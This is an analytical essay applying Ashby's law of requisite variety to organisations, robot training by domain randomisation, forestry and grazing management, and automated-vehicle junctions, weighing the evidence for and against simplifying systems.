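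The evidence for Weick's view is mostly cases. AHRQ PSNet's *Managing the Unexpected* (2016), a note on Weick and Sutcliffe's book of that name, describes the book's methods as case studies and theory-based analysis. Researchers chose many of the organisations because they had good safety records. If accident-prone plants also tell stories and employ people with varied backgrounds, those habits can't explain the difference in safety, and studying only successful plants would not reveal this. The child-abuse story has a similar weakness, since other things may have changed in Boulder when the social workers arrived.

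The same organisations also simplify a great deal. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists the traits Weick found in them, including careful attention to design and procedures as well as decentralised decisions and continuous training. A carrier crew that follows strict procedures on deck has to improvise less often. The cases make it plausible that varied, well-trained people catch problems that procedures miss, but they do not show how many accidents this prevents or whether it would work without the procedures.

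### Letting local units decide

Another way to enlarge a regulator is to use more of the people already in it. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general receives reports through ten signallers. Each sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter, so the general can learn at most 576,000 bits a day about the enemy. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. If every response has to come from him, his army can't respond to more variety than his orders can carry, however good his reports are. If he let ten divisional commanders give their own orders at the same rate, the limit would rise to 3.6 million bits a day.

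For this reason, Beer wanted a firm's operating units to run their own affairs, with head office intervening only as much as needed to hold the firm together. *Toward A Normative Theory of Normative Marketing Theory* (2012) extends the argument to whole industries. No single coordinator, however well informed and supported, can cope with an environment more complex than any individual, but a network of firms that share knowledge and direction has more variety to draw on.

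*Complexity* (2012) concludes from Ashby's law that classical hierarchical control is inadequate for work full of unanticipated variability. The law by itself doesn't establish this, because it constrains the regulator's total variety but not how that variety is arranged. A hierarchy with fast enough communication would satisfy it. Local control also has a limit that the figure of 3.6 million bits doesn't reflect. If all ten divisions have to cross the same bridge, ten independent commanders may each order their troops onto it at noon. The multiscale version of the law accounts for this problem, because parts that act independently have little complexity at the scale of the whole.

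Traffic lights that coordinate through local interactions, without a central controller, provide a small test. In *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) compared them with a traditional method that did not adapt to traffic and found that they performed close to the theoretical optimum at every density of cars. Gershenson also compared the complexity of the lights' behaviour with that of the traffic. The lights were more complex at almost all densities, and they fell furthest short of the optimum at the densities where the traffic was more complex.

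We would expect this result from the law, but it is weak evidence for local autonomy. The new lights differed from the old ones in being both local and adaptive, so a central computer that adapted to traffic might have done as well. Gershenson was also assessing a method he had invented, and managers of local offices, unlike traffic lights, have careers and budgets to protect.

### Training a robot in many simulated worlds

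Robot engineers can add variety to a controller's experience and measure what happens. They often train controllers in simulators, because real robots are slow and break, but no simulator matches reality exactly. A gripper trained to lift mugs at one simulated value of friction may drop a real mug. In domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulator so widely during training that the real world looks like one more variation.

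Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to pick up a mug. She lists the things she cannot measure exactly or expects to change, such as the texture of the table, the lighting, the mass of the mug and the friction of its handle. She gives each a range, perhaps 200 to 500 grams for the mass. Before each practice attempt, the simulator picks a value from every range. The controller, usually a neural network, receives only the camera and joint readings, not these values. A training algorithm adjusts the network to raise its average score over thousands of attempts. The engineer then runs the network on the real arm, often without further training.

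In symbols, the algorithm looks for the network settings θ that maximise

E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p.

Here ξ is one complete set of simulator values, p is the distribution the engineer chose, and J is the network's expected score in the world that ξ describes.

*Physical AI* (2026) credits Tobin and colleagues (2017) and Peng and colleagues (2018) with work on randomising appearance and dynamics that underlies much of the later transfer from simulation to real robots. OpenAI made the technique famous in 2019 with a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube after training in simulation. The team used automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of each randomised parameter once the controller performs well enough within the current one. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also widens the ranges gradually because, it reports,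 large variations cause training to diverge.

Maximising an average can lower performance in the most common conditions. Suppose a walking robot can learn a fast gait that scores 10 on a dry floor and 2 on a wet one, or a careful gait that scores 7 on both. If it trains only on dry floors, it will learn the fast gait. If it trains equally on both, the fast gait averages 6 and the careful one 7, so the robot will learn the careful gait and lose three points on every dry floor. A robot that could tell the floors apart would use the fast gait on dry floors and the careful gait on wet ones, and average 8.5.

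The careful gait is a single response to every floor, like always playing column γ in Ashby's five-row table. Varied training therefore doesn't always give a controller more responses. It may instead teach one response that is tolerable everywhere, which is closer to the passive protection of a shell than to a fencer's skill in answering each attack differently.

Recent experiments find benefits as well as this cost. *GzDRL* (2026) trained controllers to balance a pendulum on a simulated quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. One controller trained on a fixed quadrotor, and the other on a quadrotor whose mass, inertia and motor delays varied by up to 10% in either direction. In 1,000 test episodes with varying dynamics, the second controller averaged 643 and the first 440. During training, the second had scored slightly lower, 398 against 428. The test was also simulated and used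 the same kind of variation as the second controller's training, so it shows robustness only within the stated range.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared the effects of varying five things, using tests on real robots. Varying camera position and table height helped most, while varying background and lighting helped only modestly by themselves. Varying all five together gave the best results. Moving the camera changes where the robot must reach, whereas changing the colour of a tablecloth does not. Lighting still mattered somewhat because the robot has to recognise an object, such as a mug, under different lighting.

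*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested three range widths on a walking humanoid. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres a second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The intermediate ranges had already been tuned for this trade-off, so their lower error isn't surprising, and three settings are too few to locate the best width precisely. Still, the results show that a range can be too wide as well as too narrow.

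The loss doesn't always appear. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found that controllers performed similarly in simulation whether or not they were trained with randomisation, and those trained without it were, if anything, slightly slower. Varying the strength of the motors' responses brought no clear benefit, even in the real world. The bicycle's designers varied fewer things over wider ranges because this made training easier to tune.

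*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot as accurately as practical and then randomising whatever remains uncertain. If the engineer weighs the mug, she no longer has to train the controller for 500 grams. Her measurement reveals a constraint, in Ashby's sense, and the controller can use its capacity to handle the friction she could not measure. The same work warns against implausible combinations of values, which can teach a controller to ignore differences that matter.

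### Building a robot from different parts

Hein and Bongard (2026), in *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, tested whether variety inside a machine can prepare it for environments it has never encountered. They simulated bodies made of 11 point masses joined by 21 springs, some of which a small neural network could lengthen or shorten. An evolutionary algorithm, combined with training, produced 100 bodies that could all move to the right over flat ground but differed in shape and in how they moved.

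Hein and Bongard then tied the bodies together in pairs, using connectors made of five more springs with their own network. From then on, only the connector learned. It had 100 rounds of practice with 100 pairs to learn how to keep them moving to the right. The four groups of ten connectors differed in whether they practised on a body and its clone or on two different bodies, and in whether their springs were weak or strong. The pairs then went into twelve new environments, including slopes, steps, sand, wind and low gravity, with no further learning.

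Single bodies travelled almost four body lengths on flat ground but averaged slightly more than two in the new environments. Every type of pair also did worse in the new environments than on flat ground. Pairs of different bodies joined by weak connectors that had trained on different bodies did best. In some of the new environments, they did better than pairs that had trained only in that environment.

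Connectors altered the movement of the worse body more than that of the better one, and connectors that had practised on mixed pairs did this most. This does not fit one possible explanation, that a mixed pair works because at least one of its bodies is likely to suit the new ground. If that were the reason, connectors would do best to interfere as little as possible.

Hein and Bongard suggest that training with ill-matched partners had already exposed these connectors to many of the jolts and delays that a new environment causes. They compared the connectors' internal states in training with those in the new environments. In nine of the twelve environments, connectors from mixed pairs shared more states with their training than connectors from identical pairs did. In wind, connectors from mixed pairs entered about 22,000 states that had not occurred in their training, compared with about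 48,000 for those from identical pairs. This resembles Ashby's explanation of play, except that the variety comes from inside the machine.

Hein and Bongard also chained bodies into groups of five, ten and twenty, and reported that the advantage of diversity grew with group size. However, their supplement describes joining only three different bodies at the step where the uniform groups had five, so it is unclear whether they compared groups of equal size. The pairs faced a single task in an idealised simulation, and nobody has built such a machine. Diversity was not enough by itself, since pairs with strong connectors did poorly in the new environments.

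### What more responses cost

Each new response needs equipment or training, and the controller must use it in the right situations. In an example of Gershenson's, an industrial robot fits four types of screw and its owner adds two more, so the robot must distinguish six situations and act correctly in each. More responses also require more testing. In the heated house, twelve situations and three boiler settings make 36 combinations to check. With twelve boiler settings there are 144, and any of the new combinations could contain a fault.

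Testing a trained network is harder still, because it has no table to go through. Mathematicians have proved limits on how much performance a controller can lose between randomised simulation and reality, but *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the known results assume a finite set of actions. Most robots can vary a motor's force continuously, so these results don't cover them. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) reports that one such limit grows as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling the candidates loosens the guarantee more than eightfold. The robot may still work well, but the proof gives little assurance that it will. The paper studies an alternative that uses recorded data from the real robot to concentrate training on plausible simulators.

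A controller may also fail to use the responses it has. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law, so the boiler settings that the thermostat never selects don't count. In 2014, for example, the Swiss air force operated only during business hours and had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside them. Buying more fighters would have increased its intrinsic variety but left its effective variety at night at zero.

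Effective variety can fall short for other reasons. An army may have enough guns but place them where they cannot reach the attack. A company that can answer any information request may still miss its deadlines if a thousand arrive at once. In such cases, a manager can often gain more by changing a roster or a rule than by buying equipment.

Chin and colleagues describe another drawback when the controller consists of people or units with goals of their own. The freedom that lets a unit respond to more disturbances also lets it pursue goals other than those of the whole, and rules that prevent this reduce its effective variety. They call this a trade-off between variety and alignment. For example, delivery drivers who choose their own routes can avoid a flooded road without asking, but they can also spend the afternoon at home. If the company fixes every route, it will notice an absent driver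 sooner, but its drivers will be held up when a road floods.

Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is not universal, because a unit sometimes needs more variety to serve the common goal. A driver who wants to deliver on time, for example, must be free to turn around. They support their argument with examples rather than measurements, so it doesn't predict how much freedom a given company should allow. It does explain why hiring capable people can disappoint. The company either restricts them and loses much of the variety it paid for, or spends money finding out what they do with it.

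High-reliability organisations try to ease the trade-off by centralising culture and decentralising decisions. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, common goals and training keep people working towards the same end while they decide for themselves what to do. Drivers who all care about punctuality, for example, need less supervision. But people with the same training and stories may also share mistaken beliefs. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* warns that misinformation can spread quickly through an organisation whose members are so closely connected.

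## The case that simplification removes what a system depends on

Critics of variety reduction argue that a system shielded from disturbances can lose responses it already has and the chance to learn new ones. In Ashby's inequality, r ≤ g × c × k, r is the number of disturbances and c is the number of responses. A manager who reduces r normally assumes that c will stay the same. If c falls too, the system may cope no better than before with the disturbances that remain.

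In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), the ecologist C. S. Holling gives an example from the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, where two groups of grasses grow. One has deep roots and withstands drought and heavy grazing. The other puts its energy into leaves, which makes it more productive but more likely to die in a drought. Wild herds used to graze an area intensely and then leave it to recover. They preferred the leafy grasses, so each visit gave the deep-rooted ones a chance to spread.

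Ranchers kept a moderate number of cattle on the land all the time, which gave the leafy grasses a permanent advantage over the deep-rooted ones. The land produced more at first, but the deep-rooted grasses dwindled and the soil became worse at holding water. A drought that the old grassland would have survived could now let woody shrubs take over, because the ranchers had removed the bursts of heavy grazing that maintained the grassland's ability to withstand drought.

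Holling distinguishes two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to normal after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before becoming a different kind of system. When the critics write that a system loses resilience, they mean the ecological kind.

### From steady output to collapse

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, turned such cases into a general account of how management goes wrong. They accept that control is often "undeniably to our individual and collective benefit", as with safe houses, stored food and good hygiene. They object to managers who treat a poorly understood forest or fishery as a simple, well-bounded problem.

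In their account, managers suppress natural variation in something that matters to them, such as the number of insects in a forest. Output becomes steady. The agency in charge focuses on doing the same job more efficiently and stops looking for other changes. Businesses expand because they expect the steadiness to last. Meanwhile the system loses resilience, until a disturbance it once absorbed causes a collapse. People who depend on the output then demand more control, which makes the problem worse.

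Much of the evidence came from the forests of New Brunswick, in eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that strips conifers of their needles, has broken out periodically in North America's northern forests for centuries. One outbreak can kill a large share of the mature softwood in the areas it reaches (Holling, Dantzig and colleagues, *A Case Study of Forest Ecosystem/Pest Management*, 1975). In the 1950s and 1960s, managers sprayed insecticide from aircraft. Trees kept more of their needles and lived longer, pulp mills expanded, and agency staff came to believe the budworm was under control at a reasonable cost. But moderate infestations persisted over ever larger areas, and spraying became more expensive. In the late 1970s, an inventory showed that the forest did not have enough wood to supply the existing mills.

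There is good evidence that suppressing variation steadies output, at least for a time. Spraying protected the trees, and hatcheries on the west coast of North America gave fishermen larger and more predictable catches of salmon. People came to depend on this steadiness. The mills expanded, and the fishermen invested more and fished harder, until some of the less productive wild stocks died out locally. Besides spraying, Holling mentions advances in tree harvesting and pulp chemistry as reasons for the mills' growth.

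The claim about agencies relies on Holling's judgement of the ones he studied. He describes complacent staff in New Brunswick but does not compare them with staff at an agency that let its forest vary, who might have been complacent too.

The loss of resilience is the most important step in the argument and has the weakest support. In the early 1970s, Holling thought that spraying had left New Brunswick open to an outbreak deadlier than any before, but the crisis he later described was a shortage of wood. Persistent budworm damage contributed to the shortage, but so did past harvests, and overcutting can leave a forest short of trees without making it less resilient. Holling also cites the ecologist David Schindler's lake experiments, which showed that losing species with a critical function causes harm. These experiments make the argument more plausible, but they do not show that steady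 management usually drives out such species.

Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, complains that the theory's main proponents have stated it too informally and inconsistently for anyone to test it reliably. He divides it into elements that researchers could look for one at a time. He also reports a well-established counter-argument that a manager with a single goal may have to preserve whatever that goal requires. For example, the US Endangered Species Act protects individual species partly in the hope of protecting their habitats. A forester who wants spruce timber for the next two centuries has a similar reason to look after the soil.

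As a remedy, Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain the critical types and ranges of natural variation. The advice is sensible but hard to follow without knowing which variation is critical. To follow it, the African ranchers would have had to know that heavy grazing protected their land against drought.

### Scott's forest

The political scientist James C. Scott (1998) made a similar case about states in *Seeing Like a State*, which begins with the forestry that officials developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. The officials feared a shortage of wood, which would reduce the crown's revenue and drive peasants to poach fuel, but they did not know how much timber they had. A forester named Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and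 Beckmann counted the trees of each size by subtracting the leftover nails from the number he had issued. Mathematicians then worked out how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, so a forester could estimate the yield of a whole forest from a table.

Until then the foresters had simplified only their records, a step Beer would have called attenuation. They then simplified the forest to match. Broadleaved trees had made up about three-quarters of the old forests. Foresters replaced them largely with conifers, mainly Norway spruce and Scots pine, all the same age and planted in straight rows. They cleared the underbrush and hauled away dead trees and fallen branches. An inexperienced crew could now work by a few written rules, and merchants could buy logs of uniform size. Experiments became easier too, because a forester could try a fertiliser on one stand and compare it with an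 almost identical one.

The first rotation of trees was a great success for the forest's owners. It reversed the decline in the domestic supply of wood, raised the return on forest land and shortened the time between planting and felling. Foresters had originally seen spruce as a way to restore overexploited mixed forests, but it was so profitable that few of them tried to bring the mixed forests back. Forestry schools in France and the United States taught the German methods. Peasants, however, lost grazing, food and raw materials that had never appeared in the accounts.

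The trouble appeared in the second rotation, about a century after the work began. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that pure spruce typically lost 20 to 30 per cent of its production over two or three generations. By Scott's account, the first spruces had lived off nutrients that the old forest had built up in the soil. Clearing dead wood and underbrush had removed the insects, birds and mammals that helped to renew those nutrients. The uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and to pests that specialised in spruce. In response, foresters put up nesting boxes for birds, reintroduced spiders and set out ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after, but they went on planting spruce.

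Scott objected to states that used their power to impose a simplified plan and ignored what local people knew, not to science or to all simplification. He wrote that almost any analysis requires some abstraction, and *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) presents him as anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific. Retellings can make the forest story neater than he told it. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, describes the rationalists clearing all the forests and planting identical spruces in a rectangular grid, but Scott wrote that hills, storms, insects and poachers had always kept foresters from fully carrying out their plan.

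### What forest history adds

Scott acknowledges that the forests were already in poor condition when his story begins. The book's comparison between a rich old forest and an impoverished new one is partly misleading, because many of the old stands would not have survived another century of felling. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, describe a common European pattern in which forest cover shrank for centuries, then grew again after modern forestry arrived. Denmark and the German states went through this change early, and Britain and the Netherlands late.

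That pattern doesn't prove that foresters saved the forests. It generally coincided with industrialisation and the growth of cities, which could also have relieved the pressure on woodland. Hölzl and Oosthoek also warn that foresters' own histories often presented scientific forestry as the necessary answer to overuse.

Germany did not exist as a nation until 1871, and its forests never came under central administration except in the Nazi period and in communist East Germany. This complicates Scott's picture of a powerful central state, though his argument can still apply separately to Prussia and Saxony, which each had their own officials. The methods were also less purely German in origin than he suggests. *Der 'deutsche Wald' als Produkt eines transnationalen Wissenstransfers?* points to the translation of French forestry works into German in the 1760s. Their origin matters for the history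 of ideas, but it did not affect how well the spruces grew.

Monoculture probably explains some of the later decline, but Scott's evidence doesn't show how much. German foresters were already warning about disease and poorer soil in pure stands in the 1880s. But the foresters had changed several things at once. They planted one species, all the same age, and carried off the dead wood. Scott names the missing litter and wood as a major cause of the thinner soils, and a forester can grow pure spruce while leaving branches to rot. Villagers also went on grazing animals and gathering kindling, which removes nutrients under any kind of tree. Scott doesn't compare pure and mixed stands on similar soil, with the same treatment of dead wood, over more than one generation of trees, which researchers would need to do to separate these causes.

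His use of the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, is less convincing. He writes that it entered the German language to describe the worst results of simplified forestry, but Germans came to use it widely in the early 1980s, when the main suspect was air pollution, especially acid rain. Pollution damage is poor evidence about monoculture, although weak trees may have suffered more from it.

Even if monoculture caused the whole loss that Plochmann described, that loss alone does not show that planting spruce was a mistake. If the first spruces produced 50 per cent more wood than the forest they replaced, a 30 per cent fall would still leave production 5 per cent above the old forest's (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). If they produced only 20 per cent more, the same fall would leave production 16 per cent below it. Scott calls the early gains stunning but gives no figure for them. This calculation also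 leaves out the peasants' losses, the price of pesticides and the risk of losing an entire stand at once.

That last risk has since become more serious. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) reposts a report by the journalist Gabriel Popkin for *Science* on a huge dieback triggered by climate change. Popkin visited a hillside in eastern Germany that had been covered with tall, neatly arranged Norway spruce four years earlier, and found it bare except for brambles. A hillside of several species might have kept some of its trees. But climate can reduce growth in other forests too. Land and Climate Review's *Climate crisis is exposing hard truths about commercial forestry*, an opinion piece, claims that even reasonably intact forests now produce less wood, because trees that shed their leaves early in summer grow less that year.

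### Firebreaks for the expected sparks

A physicist and a control theorist, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, used an imaginary forest to show how a system can become very good at handling expected disturbances and vulnerable to others. Their forest is a square grid, 32 cells by 32 in the examples. Each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, that tree burns along with every other tree connected to it through a chain of neighbours. Lines of empty cells act as firebreaks. The yield is

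Y = ρ − F,

where ρ is the share of cells with trees and F is the share of all cells that a spark can be expected to burn.

If a forester plants trees at random on a large grid, the yield rises with the number of trees until they fill about 59 per cent of the cells. Beyond that density, most trees form a single connected mass, and one spark can destroy nearly all of it. A designed forest can be much denser. Carlson and Doyle had a computer add trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most, given the chance of a spark in every cell. This produced compact blocks of trees separated by barriers, with yields above 0.9.

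Suppose a narrow strip of forest has 120 trees in a row, and the forester can cut seven firebreaks, dividing it into eight blocks. Nine sparks in ten land in the western half. With one break in the middle, the best plan is to divide the west into six blocks of 10 trees and the east into two blocks of 30. A spark then burns an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 trees. With eight equal blocks, it would burn an average of 15. The table shows what happens if the sparks start landing elsewhere.

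| Where sparks land | Optimised breaks | Equal blocks | No breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% west, 10% east | 12 | 15 | 120 |
| Half in each | 20 | 15 | 120 |
| 10% west, 90% east | 28 | 15 | 120 |

Compared with equal blocks, the optimised plan saves three trees per spark if the forecast is right and loses thirteen more if it is exactly backwards. Even then, it does far better than having no breaks. So the example is an argument against trusting one forecast too much, rather than against firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle found the same weakness in their grid. When they spread sparks evenly over a layout designed for a bell-shaped distribution, larger fires became more common than smaller ones, in proportion to their size. The layouts were also sensitive to small mistakes, since a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. A forester can guard against such mistakes by planting less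 densely, but this reduces the yield.

In the strip, the best block size is proportional to one over the square root of the local frequency of sparks. The west gets nine times as many sparks as the east, so its blocks should be a third of the size. Frequent sparks therefore cause small fires, and rare ones cause large fires. With a smoothly varying distribution of sparks, Carlson and Doyle found that the sizes of large fires followed a power law,

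P(fire of at least c trees) ∝ c^(−α).

If α is 1, for example, fires of at least 100 trees are a tenth as common as fires of at least 10. If fire sizes followed a bell curve, very large fires would be almost impossible. The power law appeared even when the sparks followed the tail of a bell curve. But the optimised forests had much smaller fires on average than random ones, so a power law does not by itself mean that the design has failed.

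Other researchers doubt how much the power law reveals. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that optimisation can also produce other distributions with many large events, depending on what the designer optimises and under what limits. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume other power laws to derive their own in a generalised version of the model. *Complex Systems* (2011) lists rival explanations, including "rich get richer" processes in which large things attract further growth. A power law in records of real fires or power cuts is therefore not enough to conclude that optimisation caused it.

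Carlson and Doyle considered the power law the least important feature of their model, which they described as "at best remotely connected with forest management". The model has only one kind of tree, so it cannot test Scott's claims about mixed forests. It also leaves out firefighting and any human response to a change in where sparks fall, whereas a real forester could cut a new firebreak in the east after a few bad summers. An optimised system's vulnerability to new disturbances matters most when conditions change faster than people can rebuild, or when the first new disturbance leaves nothing to protect. Power grids and computer networks, which Carlson and Doyle offer as real examples, may sometimes meet these conditions, but Carlson and Doyle did not measure how far either had been optimised.

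### Successes that the critics leave out

Defenders of simplification can reply that the critics chose cases because those cases had gone wrong. Scott's subtitle is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, and Holling and Meffe set out to explain a pathology. If a hundred schemes simplify an environment, another hundred leave it alone, and twenty in each group fail, then simplifying made no difference to the rate of failure. But a writer who studies only the twenty simplifying schemes that failed will find simplification in every one, and will probably find something important that each had suppressed. The studies of high-reliability organisations have the opposite bias, towards successes.

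The successes are also large. Shipping containers have standardised cargo for decades, and few people would give up the clean water and stored grain that come from controlling nature. Even the German spruces did well for a whole rotation, which can last eighty years, longer than almost any business plan covers.

The critics can answer that their theory predicts early success. The African pastures and the German forests both looked excellent before they declined, so a scheme that works today may still decline later. This is a fair warning, but unless somebody specifies how long the decline should take, the theory is hard to refute, because any lasting success can be counted as a failure that hasn't happened yet.

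The critics' own writing suggests that simplification is riskier in some systems than in others. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) accepted that steady performance is a reasonable aim for a device that engineers build for specific tasks in a narrow range of predictable conditions, such as a dishwasher. A forest doesn't fit that description because its soil, insects and trees keep changing one another. Many of the systems that people want to simplify fall between these two cases, and the theory gives less guidance about them.

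The failure of central control does not show that the opposite would work. Cox points out that private companies simplify as readily as states do, and that communities managing their own resources can also treat symptoms instead of causes. Removing all control may let everyone overuse a shared pasture.

Holling looked for a counterexample to his own theory and found one in warm-blooded animals. Birds and mammals have flourished while keeping their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. He compared the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive. The range was about 40 °C for cold-blooded animals on land, 30 °C for those in water, where temperatures vary less, and 20 °C for warm-blooded animals. He concluded that reducing variation always reduces the resilience of whatever part of the system is under control. Three groups of animals are weak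 evidence for "always", since warm-blooded animals differ from the others in many ways besides having a steadier temperature.

The loss was worth it for birds and mammals because a steady internal temperature let them stay active in places too hot or too cold for their competitors. Holling counts five mechanisms that control this temperature, from evaporative cooling to generating extra heat. They work over different but overlapping ranges, so one can take over where another fails. He found similar overlap among 35 species of insect-eating birds in the forests of eastern Canada. Some eat budworm larvae steadily at many densities, while others eat heavily only within a narrow range. Holling thought managers should imitate this overlap. The New Brunswick agency had relied on insecticide instead. But the birds affected the timing of budworm outbreaks without preventing them. The forest recovered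 from each outbreak, as it had for centuries, but a pulp mill might have gone out of business in the meantime.

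## How much does restricting roads to automated vehicles gain?

Engineers design roads for a narrow set of tasks, but the people who use them adjust to one another and to whatever the engineers change. Automated driving is a useful test of variety reduction because some companies and governments have built cars that can handle ordinary streets, while others have set aside roads where vehicles have less to handle.

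### Where an automated vehicle may drive

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle is the stated set of road, weather, traffic and time conditions its makers designed it for. A company might design a taxi for the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, by day or night but not in snow. On the automation scale from SAE International, an engineering association, a Level 2 vehicle needs a driver who watches the road all the time, a Level 4 vehicle drives without human supervision inside its ODD, and a Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere a person could.

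A restriction works if the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) covers every disturbance that the road's design still allows (the permitted set).

The mildest restriction is a mapped service area, which limits where the automated vehicle can go without excluding other traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, works this way. In May 2026 it paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, a newspaper article on its Phoenix operation. Other drivers in Phoenix did not have to change anything.

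The remaining forms exclude people. A dedicated lane keeps other traffic out of one strip of road, sometimes only at certain hours. On a closed site, such as a mine or a container terminal, the owner decides who comes in. A ban on human driving would cover a whole town or country, but pedestrians and cyclists would still use the streets.

### Counting the situations at a junction

Suppose one road user is waiting on each approach to a four-way junction. Each road user may be an automated car, a human-driven car, a motorcycle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, and may turn left, turn right, go straight on or stay put. Each approach then has 5 × 4 = 20 possible states, so the junction has 20⁴ = 160,000 possible states, or 17.3 bits. Allowing only automated cars reduces this by a factor of 625, to 4⁴ = 256 states, or 8 bits.

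A ban on human driving would achieve much less than this. It would remove human-driven cars and motorcycles but leave three kinds of user, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 situations, or 14.3 bits. This saves 3 bits out of a possible 9.3.

The count treats every kind of user as equally likely. If 90 per cent of the users on each approach are of one kind, and the other four kinds share the rest equally, the uncertainty about kind is 0.67 bits per approach instead of 2.32. Excluding the four rarer kinds then removes about 2.7 bits of uncertainty across the junction, not 9.3. This reduction may still matter a great deal if one of the rarer kinds is a child on a bicycle, because entropy doesn't measure how serious an outcome would be.

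Both totals also leave out weather and timing. Three kinds of weather would triple them, to 480,000 and 768. If each user could arrive in any of ten seconds, both totals would be multiplied by 10,000. But automated cars can send one another their expected arrival times, which cyclists generally do not do.

The count's biggest omission is that many of the 160,000 situations call for the same response. A car that gives way to anything on a collision course with it can handle thousands of them the same way. So the count is an upper limit on how much exclusion simplifies the junction, and a car's actual task could be much easier.

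### Booking a path through the junction

Exclusion can do more than shorten the list of situations if the vehicles that remain will take instructions. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, designed a junction without traffic lights in which cars book their way across. A computer at the junction, the intersection manager, handles the bookings as follows:

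1. An approaching car sends a request with its arrival time, speed, size, intended direction and ability to accelerate and brake.
2. The manager has divided the junction into a grid of tiles. It simulates the car's path and notes which tiles the car would occupy at each moment, plus a safety margin.
3. It first tries a path on which the car accelerates to full speed. If that path needs a tile that another car has booked for the same moment, the manager tries one at constant speed.
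4. If either path is free, the manager books the tiles and sends the car a confirmation, including how it must accelerate. Otherwise it refuses.
5. A refused car slows down and asks again. It may not enter without a booking.

Say a northbound car has booked the centre tile from 12.6 to 12.9 seconds after noon. An eastbound car then requests a path that would put it there at 12.8 seconds. The manager rejects the request, the eastbound car slows a little, and its next request puts it on the tile at 13.4 seconds. Both cars cross without stopping. If a message goes missing, the car acts as if it has no booking, so the loss causes delay but no collision.

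The manager serves requests in the order they arrive, which *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) defends as a simple rule that needs very little information. Alone, this rule would let cars further back book the space that the front car needs. Dresner and Stone therefore had the manager refuse the cars behind a refused car until that car has had its chance to book.

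In Ashby's terms, the other cars' movements are no longer purely disturbances. The manager now controls part of what each car used to have to react to, because it decides when the other cars cross and how they accelerate.

Dresner and Stone first simulated an intersection with one lane in each direction and about one car a second. This was more traffic than any of the traffic-light timings they tried could handle, but a booking system with a grid of only four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey. In a fuller simulation with three lanes each way and cars that could turn, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. This was close to the delay when simulated cars could drive through one another, which no real system could beat.

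These gains are partly due to comparing the system with traffic lights that followed fixed timetables. Gershenson's adaptive lights also did much better than lights that ignored the traffic, without excluding anyone. The simulated cars never skidded, and no pedestrians crossed. The system also had little margin for failure. When Dresner and Stone disabled one car in a six-lane version and the manager didn't respond, more than 70 cars crashed before the pile-up slowed, although warnings to the other cars could cut this to one or two.

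### The last five per cent

Dresner and Stone also designed a version for mixed traffic. Human drivers obey ordinary traffic lights, and an automated car facing a red light may cross if it can book a path that avoids every lane with a green or yellow light. With only human drivers, the system works as ordinary traffic lights. Average delays fell only modestly as the share of human drivers dropped to 50 and then 10 per cent.

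The large improvement came when human drivers made up 5 per cent or less of the traffic, because the manager could then give a green light to one lane at a time and leave the rest of the junction to the automated cars. Human drivers waited a long time for their turn. In light traffic they waited longer than at normal lights, but in heavy traffic they still gained.

Even then, a few human drivers take away most of the junction's capacity. When Dresner and Stone tested breakdowns, they set traffic near the most each version of the junction could manage, and they gave the one with 5 per cent human drivers a third as much traffic as the fully automated one. By that rough measure, automating the last 5 per cent of vehicles tripled the traffic the junction could manage. A city that went from all human drivers to half would gain little by comparison.

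This is the best evidence that excluding human-driven cars increases control, and it favours nearly complete exclusion. But some of the loss came from the manager's inability to detect human drivers, as well as from human driving itself. For safety, the manager kept the path of every green lane clear in case a human-driven car was there, even if the lane was empty. Dresner and Stone thought that a manager able to detect human drivers might do better. Sensors at the junction, or a transmitter in each old car, might therefore recover some of the capacity without a ban.

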